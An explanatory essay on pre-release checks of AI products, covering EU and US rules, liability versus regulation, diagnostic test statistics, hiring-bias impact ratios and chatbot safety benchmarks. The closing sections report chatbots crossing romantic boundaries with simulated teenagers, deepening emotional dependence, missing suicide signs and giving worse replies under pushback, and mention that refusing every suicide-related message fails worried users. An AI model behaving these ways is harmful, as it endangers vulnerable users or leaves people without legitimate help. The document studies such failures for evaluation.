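# Safety checks on AI products before release, and what they change for users

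## What it means to check an AI product before release

A pre-release check on an AI product is a test, assessment or audit done before people can use the product. The developer, an outside organisation or a public authority may carry it out. Governments require such checks for some products, including much medical software and, in China, public chatbots. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run checks that no law requires. The practice comes from older safety rules for goods such as medicines, lifts and toys. Those rules are hard to apply to AI because the same software can behave differently for each customer and can change after it is sold.

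### From developer to applicant

To make a tool that screens job applications, a developer trains a model to compare CVs with job descriptions. A vendor, often the same company, builds the model into a product with scores, rankings and settings. An employer buys the product, chooses which features to switch on, and may set a score below which no recruiter reads the application. The applicant sends a CV and gets an interview, a rejection or no reply. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, the law's category for AI in certain sensitive uses or in regulated products.

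Real supply chains can be longer. Job applicants sued Workday, an American maker of personnel software, in 2023, alleging that its screening features discriminate. In its latest court filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also says it made none of the hiring decisions. The court has not ruled on these arguments. Whoever wins, applicants face a real difficulty because everyone in the chain can blame the next party, as Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* notes.

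A check could come at any of these steps. The developer could run the model on old CVs. The vendor could test the finished product and compare how often it recommends men and women. The employer could try it on past applicants, with its own cut-off score, before relying on it. Each check would find different problems. If an employer set the tool to favour recent graduates and it then rejected older people, the developer's test could not have caught that, because the setting did not yet exist. But a small employer has too few applicants to detect a modest bias, while a vendor with thousands of customers has enough.

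There is some evidence that audits can miss bias when they pool results. Researchers who studied hiring data from one vendor told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they found a good deal of bias, although the vendor's published audits, which pooled results, showed no measurable bias. A tool that favours women at one employer and men at another may look unbiased when the results are averaged.

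### Evaluation, assessment, audit, certificate, permission

People use these words loosely, and a company that announces an "independent assessment" may mean any of several things.

Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. A pre-release evaluation is one done before the product reaches users. It produces a finding, for example that a screening tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, but it does not have to set a pass mark.

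ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines a conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. In EU law, it is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For many products, the provider may do this itself. The result depends heavily on the requirements. If they call for good records and a stated accuracy rate but don't limit the gap between men and women, the tool with the 30 and 24 percent rates passes.

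In an audit, someone gathers information about a product, process or management system and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC call the same statement a declaration when the provider makes it about its own product, and they note that neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee.

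Government authorisation is permission from a public authority that a product must have before anyone can lawfully sell or use it. The authority may rely on a company's tests or an auditor's findings, but it makes the decision itself. A vendor could evaluate its hiring tool, have the test records audited and get the tool certified without any authority having approved it. The lack of a certificate keeps a product off the market only where the law or buyers require one.

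### Who looks, and at what

The ISO/IEC standard sorts checks by the interest of whoever performs them. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product or hires a consultant whose work it controls. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as an employer that tries out a screening tool before buying it. The standard also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group because they act for users, although most people would call a regulator's check independent. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by an organisation that neither built nor bought the system.

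The developer of an AI product knows the most about it but also has the strongest commercial reason to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outside reviewers don't face that pressure, but most can examine only what the company has published or what any customer could try.

A check before release can examine a model, a product or a company's procedures, and which of these it examines matters as much as who does the checking. A model is the trained network. A product is the model together with its interface, settings, data sources and safeguards. A company's procedures include how it tests, who can stop a release and how it handles complaints. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one of these as if it were the whole, because a company with a sound model can still have weak security or make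 a careless release decision. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification, adds that most current evaluation measures a model's outputs under controlled conditions, but not what happens to people once an organisation uses the model.

Checks on a company's procedures are the easiest to mistake for checks on the product itself. One European standard for the AI Act covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. It appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. If a company follows such a standard, people have some reason to trust how it works, but they still don't know whether a particular hiring tool rejects too many disabled applicants.

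### How a check reaches the user

A check can change the product if testers find a fault and the developer repairs it. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test frontier models, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Users of those models benefited without needing to know about the tests. Checks outside a release procedure can also lead to changes. The ICO (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that make recruitment AI and issued almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. Accepting a recommendation does not mean carrying it out, though, and the regulator's examples concern the handling of personal data more than hiring decisions.

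A check can also change whether a product is released, and to whom. An authority may refuse to approve it, or the developer may drop it, delay it or withhold it from a country where complying with the rules costs too much. In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small or vetted group, then widens access later. These restrictions protect people from bad products but also deprive them of good ones. Users have trouble noticing either effect because they haven't seen the products.

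Finally, a check can change what people believe about a product. Certification labels are meant to do this, and so are system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and known risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain why belief matters. When buyers cannot tell a careful product from a careless one, they discount every seller's claims equally, so the careful seller earns nothing extra for its care. A credible certificate would let buyers reward that care. But a system's perceived trustworthiness, how far users think it deserves trust, can differ from its actual trustworthiness. A label on a poor tool may leave people worse off than no label, because they stop watching the tool for problems.

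All this is simplest when the user is also the buyer, but the person affected is often neither. An employer buys the screening tool and a hospital buys the software that reads scans, while the applicant and the patient do not choose it. Many applicants do not know that a tool is involved, which Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives as one likely reason for the small number of lawsuits. The report also cites surveys in which more than 80 percent of US employers use AI in hiring.

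A certificate can help a job applicant only by influencing which hiring tool the employer chooses, and the employer's interests are slightly different from the applicant's. The employer will notice a bad hire but will never meet a good candidate whom the tool rejected. The ICO tried to narrow this gap by publishing questions for recruiters to ask vendors before buying a tool. Still, most of the protection for people who cannot choose the tool has to come from changes to the product and limits on its sale.

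### Checks in advance or liability afterwards

A government could instead let companies sell first, watch the products in use and make the companies pay for harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that, for accidents in general, the choice between the two approaches depends on whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

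The case for checking AI products before release is strongest where victims rarely sue or the company could not pay for the harm. In those cases, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm, so it has a financial reason to spend less on prevention than the harm would justify. Suppose a flaw in a screening tool will cost job applicants $10 million in lost wages, and fixing it costs $3 million. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance of having to pay the $10 million, its expected cost is $2 million, so it saves money by leaving the flaw in.

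A job applicant who hears nothing back has little to take to a court, and the European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 or more people who joined the age claim against it. Bot Mutiny reports that the hearing on whether they may continue as a group is set for March 2027, more than three years after the suit began. A payment would not give back the missed years of a career, and in medicine the loss may be a life. Researchers who spoke to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab say their hiring data show that when many firms rely on one vendor, some applicants can be shut out of interviews altogether. Catching a fault before release prevents it from spreading across firms in this way.

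One argument for waiting until after release to deal with harm is that so little is known beforehand that regulators have to guess which harms to test for. The developer usually knows more, and if it expects to pay for harm, it has a reason to act on everything it knows, including dangers the test doesn't cover. Advance checks also add costs to every product, even harmless ones, whereas courts examine only products that have allegedly hurt someone, so they can examine each one more closely. Delay can hurt people too. Patients who would have benefited from a good diagnostic tool a year earlier, for example, have nobody to sue. Checks also don't compensate people who are harmed, as damages do.

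This case is stronger for AI in one respect, because a product's effects depend so much on how it is used. According to Workday, 112 of the employers to which the plaintiffs applied had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Facts like this come out through lawsuits or monitoring, and no test before release could have revealed them. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, concede that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

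Liability is not necessarily gentler on companies than safety standards set in advance. Courts make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful new activity. Safety standards can reduce that risk if companies that meet them face smaller penalties later or, in some situations, none. But a weak standard then protects a company as well as a strong one would.

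Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better. The balance between them should differ by product. Liability looks weak for hiring software, where the harm is spread thinly across many people who seldom know about it, and for a frontier model that could help someone cause more damage than any company could pay for. It looks more adequate for an AI office assistant whose business customers can see its mistakes and afford lawyers.

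Existing regimes strike that balance very differently, and not every check before release includes the power to stop the release. The EU's requirements for hiring software do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. In the EU rows below, a notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments.

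| Regime | Product covered | Who checks | Does a failure block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Hiring software, credit scoring and others | Usually the provider | Yes in law, though no authority approves the product first |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The most capable models | The developer, under EU supervision | No prior approval; the Commission can step in later |
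| EU medical device rules | Medical AI | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Yes |
| US medical device rules | Medical AI | The Food and Drug Administration, unless the device type is exempt | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | Chatbots and similar public services | The provider, then the internet regulator | Yes |
| New York City's hiring law | Automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | A missing audit bars use; a poor result does not |
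| California's frontier AI law | Frontier models | The developer, which publishes a report | No |

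## Which products must be checked, and when

No government checks every AI product. In the EU, for example, a spam filter or a video game can go on sale without any AI check. Legislators have used four kinds of criteria to decide which products must be checked: what the product is for, what kind of product contains the AI, how much computation was used to train the model (often combined with the size of the company), and who the users are.

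Of the possible triggers for a check, a product's use follows the harm most closely. Software that ranks documents does little damage if it sorts recipes but may do a lot if it sorts job applicants. However, the rules go by intended use. The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some influence over whether the rules apply to it.

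Rules that require a check based on the kind of product rely on older safety law. For example, a medical device already needs a check, so the AI inside it can go through the same procedure. This saves effort, but no older product law was written for chatbots.

Training computation works as a criterion for which general-purpose models must be checked, because a company can count the operations used in training before anyone knows how people will use the model. The count is only a rough guide to danger, since it doesn't measure what the model can do.

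Few rules depend on who uses the product. Exceptions include China's rules for generative AI, which cover services offered to the public, and some newer chatbot laws, which depend on whether children use the product. Under the AI Act, who uses a product mainly affects when it must comply. An old hiring tool may stay outside the rules for as long as private companies use it, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

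### The EU's two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The provider classifies its own system and national authorities supervise the classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The product route covers AI in products regulated by the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be such a product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component. The component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure must endanger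 them. In a lift, AI that detects a hand between closing doors would count, but AI that predicts where the lift should wait would not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. The EU has to write matching requirements into the separate laws for those goods.

The other route applies only to specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's examples include exam scoring and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new act of Parliament.

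These rules also apply to foreign providers that sell in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. They cover systems that an organization builds and uses itself, such as an employer's screening tool. Laboratory research and testing before release are exempt, so the check must be complete by the first sale or first use.

### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system is not high-risk, even though its use appears in Annex III, if the system poses no significant risk because its job is limited. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, flag departures from past human decisions for a person to review, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to judge things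 such as their performance at work.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, because without one, a tool that renames CV files would need the same paperwork as one that ranks the applicants. But the company that saves money from the exemption also decides whether it applies, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale.

A provider that considers its system exempt must record its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept this registration in 2026 but shortened it, and the public entry no longer has to summarise those reasons. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but a rejected applicant or a journalist who looks up the tool will find much less information.

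### Thresholds for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The provider may contest this presumption. The Commission may also place a model below this threshold in the same category, based partly on how many businesses and people use it.

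The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the Illinois one in about 116.

The Illinois law also has a revenue threshold. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report on matters such as the model's intended uses, but only a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, must assess catastrophic risks under a published safety framework. The threshold is meant to spare small companies, but a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations is not small. A start-up with billions from investors and few sales would have to publish the basic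 report, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not need a risk assessment or an audit, however dangerous its model was.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same two thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. Moving offices would do little to help a developer avoid these laws, because New York's applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and California's and Illinois's set no minimum amount of local activity.

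The Illinois statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The duties to follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also explains. The subsection on reports for new models has no date of its own, so by its plain wording those reports are due from January 2027. DLA Piper gives the start date as 1 January 2027, with audits a year later, while the local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date to 2028.

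All these thresholds depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including claims about computation.

### Why the EU's dates moved

The EU originally planned to apply its high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

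The delay happened mainly because companies lacked the harmonised standards meant to help them comply. Once the EU has cited these technical standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The European Parliament's research service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The EU argues in the amendment's preamble that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without good reason.

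That argument has some merit, since a vendor cannot easily prove that its tool is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But the new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same problem in December 2027.

The delay also gives companies longer to put products on the market under the old rules. A high-risk system already on sale when the new rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model without a new assessment. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years if its only customers were private employers and its design didn't change significantly. This gives the vendor a reason not to fix a flaw thoroughly, because the repair might count as a significant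 change and bring the whole product under the rules.

### When a changed product needs a new check

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" after release, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A vendor that described monthly retraining in its first assessment could keep retraining on that schedule without another one. If it added a feature that scores video interviews, it would probably need a new assessment.

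A customer or reseller takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over documents and give technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

For frontier models, a new version triggers the requirement. In Illinois, a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, so customers may not be able to read the report before the model is released. The Illinois General Assembly leaves it to large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

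These rules suit products that change rarely and visibly, as a lift does when it gets a new motor. Many AI products change every week. Suppose that a screening tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 29 percent of women at launch, and that each weekly update lowers the women's rate by a tenth of a percentage point. No single update would look substantial, but after a year the tool would shortlist only about 24 percent of women. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, that company's updates may have caused the changes.

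Checking every update would be worse, because an assessment that takes months could not finish before the product changed again, and vendors would have to hold back security fixes while they waited.

The AI Act lets providers plan changes in advance, but a plan that only promises "regular improvements" could cover almost anything, and a detailed list of updates would soon be out of date. Limits on results would probably work better. The provider could commit to a maximum gap in results between men and women, measure it after each update, and have the tool assessed again if the gap grew too large, whatever the cause. This would catch slow drift, but only in what the provider chose to measure.

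### Three products and the triggers they meet

The table applies the four triggers to an AI that reads heart scans, a CV screener and a general chatbot.

| Trigger | Heart-scan reader | CV screener | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Not a listed use in the EU | Listed in the EU | Depends on how the provider presents it |
| Kind of product | Medical device | None | None |
| Computation | Far below the thresholds | Usually far below | Above them, if it runs on a frontier model |
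| Users | Seldom matters | Public authorities' older tools must comply by 2030 | China's rules apply if it is open to the public |

**Heart-scan reader.** EU law sorts medical devices into four main risk classes and puts software that informs a diagnosis in Class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need approval from a notified body, and RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, explains that this makes the AI high-risk. The postponement to August 2028 matters less for this software than for hiring tools, because the device rules already require a check before sale.

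A hospital that builds the same software for its own patients may not have to follow the high-risk rules. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, classes in-house devices as not high-risk because no notified body examines them. A misread scan poses the same risk to the patient, but the software reaches fewer people. Which software counts as high-risk could also change, because the EU is considering new classification rules for medical software, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

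**CV screener.** A tool that filters or scores job applicants is high-risk because of its use. Its vendor cannot avoid this classification by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not change the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. The vendor cannot use the self-granted exemption either, because scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling. A tool that only copies CVs into a standard layout could qualify for it. The vendor's best chance of avoiding the checks is to put the scoring tool on sale before 2 December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. In the United States, the frontier laws do not cover an ordinary screener, but New York City's audit rule does if an employer there uses it.

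A general chatbot and the model it is built on can fall under different rules. The model may exceed the computation thresholds in the EU and the American states. Whether the chatbot is also a high-risk system depends on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its chatbot as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A ban on recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising showed recruiters ranking candidates with the chatbot. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance firm, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

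A provider can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category by clearly and consistently excluding its use in hiring. An employer that sets it up to rank job applicants anyway may legally become its provider. The employer would then have to carry out a conformity assessment of a system whose model it did not train and cannot inspect, and the chatbot's maker would not have to help.

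## How products are tested for accuracy, bias and harm to users

Testers give an AI product a set of cases and compare the results with a standard. For software that reads scans, the standard is the correct diagnosis. For a hiring tool, it is usually similar treatment of different groups, and for a chatbot, it is a list of what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. All three tests are designed in much the same way, and a careless or biased tester can make a test unreliable before anyone runs the product.

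### Designing the test

If a company wants to sell software that looks for narrowed heart arteries on scans, testers first need a claim about it that could turn out to be false. For example, they can test whether it flags at least 85 percent of patients who have a narrowed artery and no more than 10 percent of those who don't. The claim that it "helps doctors detect heart disease" is too vague to test, because no result would contradict it.

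Next, the testers choose patients, who should resemble those on whom hospitals will use the software, including difficult cases such as patients with blurred images or several illnesses. The developer must not have trained the software on these patients' scans, or it could score well because it had memorized them. The testers also need a more reliable way to find out who has a narrowed artery, such as an examination with a catheter.

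Testers have to set the pass mark before they see the results. This kind of software usually gives each scan a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a scan is flagged. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. Testers who can move the cut-off, leave out a hospital or redefine "narrowed" after seeing the results can make almost any product pass.

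Testers should use the version and settings that customers will get. Even experienced companies make setup mistakes. OpenAI revised its model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the test wrongly, according to the card's change log.

Finally, the testers report how uncertain the result is. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 patients who have a narrowed artery. Another hundred patients would give a slightly different number. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the test many times, 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true rate. Here the range is about 83 to 94 percent. If the company promised 85 percent, the software passes when the pass mark applies to the observed rate but fails when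 it applies to the bottom of the range, so the pass mark should specify which.

### Accuracy on average and in each group

Suppose the test included 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had a narrowed artery.

| | Narrowed artery | No narrowed artery |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 45 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5 percent. A program that never flagged anyone would be right for 90 percent of these patients but would miss everyone with the condition, so testers of diagnostic tools report sensitivity and specificity separately.

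The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on how common the illness is, as well as on these two numbers. In this test, 90 of the 135 flags, or two in three, were correct. If a clinic used the same software to screen the general public, and only one person in 100 had a narrowed artery, 10,000 scans would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of the flags would be correct. Testing the software on hospital patients therefore does not show that it is suitable for screening the public.

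A good average can also hide a bad result for some patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 people with a narrowed artery were men and 20 were women, and the software found 78 of the men and 12 of the women. Its sensitivity would be 97.5 percent for men and 60 percent for women. The overall figure would still be 90 percent because most of the sick patients in the test were men.

With only 20 women, the confidence interval for the software's sensitivity in women runs from about 39 to 78 percent, which is enough to show a serious problem but not how large it is. If the software had found 17 of the 20, the result would have looked fine, but the testers still couldn't have ruled out a much lower true rate. Testers can address this by recruiting more women than their share of patients would suggest and setting a separate pass mark for them. They can't do this for every possible group, though. If they check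 20 groups, each with a 5 percent chance of looking bad by luck alone, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will. It is better to choose in advance a few groups for which there is some reason to expect problems, and to make sure each is large enough.

### Bias in hiring tools

Hiring software is harder to test than diagnostic software, whose results can be checked against a medical examination, because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. Most bias tests therefore compare how often the tool selects people from different groups.

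The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Under the American four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. They generally don't treat a higher ratio that way. This tool's ratio is below 0.80, although selecting eight more women would have raised it to exactly 0.80.

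The ratio does not account for how many people applied. The table compares the original test with one on a tenth of the applicants. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool really selected men and women at the same rate.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 200 of 500 | 120 of 400 | 0.75 | About 0.2 percent |
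| 90 | 20 of 50 | 12 of 40 | 0.75 | About 32 percent |

By convention, a difference is statistically significant when this probability is below 5 percent. The gap in the large test easily meets that standard, but the gap in the small one does not. The small test still doesn't show that the tool treats men and women equally, because with only 90 applicants the true gap could be anything from 30 percentage points in favour of men to 10 points in favour of women.

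According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 might not count against an employer if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* concludes that, without these qualifications, the four-fifths rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and wrongly condemn fair practices a substantial fraction of the time. For example, if an even-handed tool gave each of 50 men and 40 women a 35 percent chance of selection, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about four times in ten.

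The impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) discusses this among the rule's weaknesses. If a tool only weeds out obviously unsuitable applications and rejects 2 percent of men and 6 percent of women, women are three times as likely to be rejected, yet the impact ratio is 0.96 (0.94 ÷ 0.98). If a tool at a very selective employer selects 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

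Most importantly, the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) makes this the central question for any screening device under American civil rights law. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law at work. A tool that chose the best 40 percent of the men and a random 40 percent of the women would have a perfect ratio of 1.0, but it would turn away most of the best women. The women it selected would do worse in the job on average than the men, which might convince the employer that women are weaker candidates. On the other hand, a ratio of 0.75 might have an innocent explanation if the job requires a licence that a smaller share of the female applicants hold.

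An employer could find out more by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. This costs money, but it is the closest thing hiring has to an independent diagnosis. The ratio also can't detect bias against people who never applied. The federal rule covers only race, sex and ethnic groups, while the Workday lawsuit includes a claim about age.

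The rule may not survive as federal policy. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unintentional discrimination are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). A proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers would still have reason to calculate impact ratios because New York City's bias audit law requires them.

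### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot can say almost anything, so testing one requires sample conversations, a rubric that describes good and bad replies, and a person or program to do the grading.

The simplest test is a list of scripted messages, each sent in a new conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts its self-harm messages into requests that show clear risk, harmless ones such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction. The harmless requests are included because a chatbot that refused every message mentioning suicide would score perfectly on the risky ones but fail to help a worried parent.

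Scripted messages are easy to run and repeat, but they miss chatbots that respond safely at first and harmfully later in a conversation. In a multi-turn test, a second AI model plays the user. Testers give it a character, a goal and some facts to reveal along the way, and it writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model gave harmless replies to 99.9 percent of scripted harmful requests about child safety but behaved appropriately throughout only 84 percent of longer conversations, plus or minus 6 points. The two figures measure different things, since a long conversation gives the model many chances to fail, but the lower figure still matters because users have long conversations.

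Those results are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its claude.ai chat product. In claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately in all of the longer conversations. A business that builds its own chatbot on the model doesn't get that protection unless it writes similar instructions.

Graders look for different things depending on the harm. On self-harm, a polite and sympathetic reply may still fail. The rubric in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which covers suicide risk, checks whether the chatbot notices signs of risk and asks direct questions about them. It separates replies that do damage from those that merely miss an opportunity. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test that grades every turn of a 20-turn conversation for how serious the user's risk has become and whether the chatbot has recognised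 it.

Tests for sexual content involving minors simulate two kinds of user. One is an adult who wants help exploiting children, and the chatbot should refuse. The other is a teenager who tries to start a romantic or sexual role-play, and the chatbot should decline without shaming the teenager or cutting off other help.

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these harms to define, because users often want warmth. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship, sorts replies into those that deepen the user's attachment, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. A reply that presents the chatbot as better company than people deepens attachment. Reminding the user that the chatbot is software, or pointing them to friends and family, counts as maintaining a boundary.

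Companies may not test for a harm until after it has become a problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance that did not exist when OpenAI launched the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model. When OpenAI later ran the test on that version, which millions of people had already used, 51 percent of its replies were acceptable, compared with 98 percent for the October update. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so these are not the rates ordinary users would have experienced.

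### Two benchmarks and why they disagree

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points, such as when the chatbot refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. The simulated teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could measure the effect of pushing back. Another model then graded the conversations on 22 criteria.

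The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the applicable criteria. When the researchers added a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, the failure rate fell to 24.9 percent, with improvement in every chatbot but not for every harm.

| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
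| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

An instruction can stop a chatbot from flirting with a teenager because the chatbot only has to avoid doing something. The instruction didn't help chatbots respond to veiled hints about suicide, which they have to notice and act on. The improvement on dependence is also smaller than it looks, because many replies went from failing the criterion to only partly meeting it. Simulated teenagers could also get worse replies by pushing back. Without the instruction, pushback raised the rate of failures for giving a mental health diagnosis by almost 12 percentage points.

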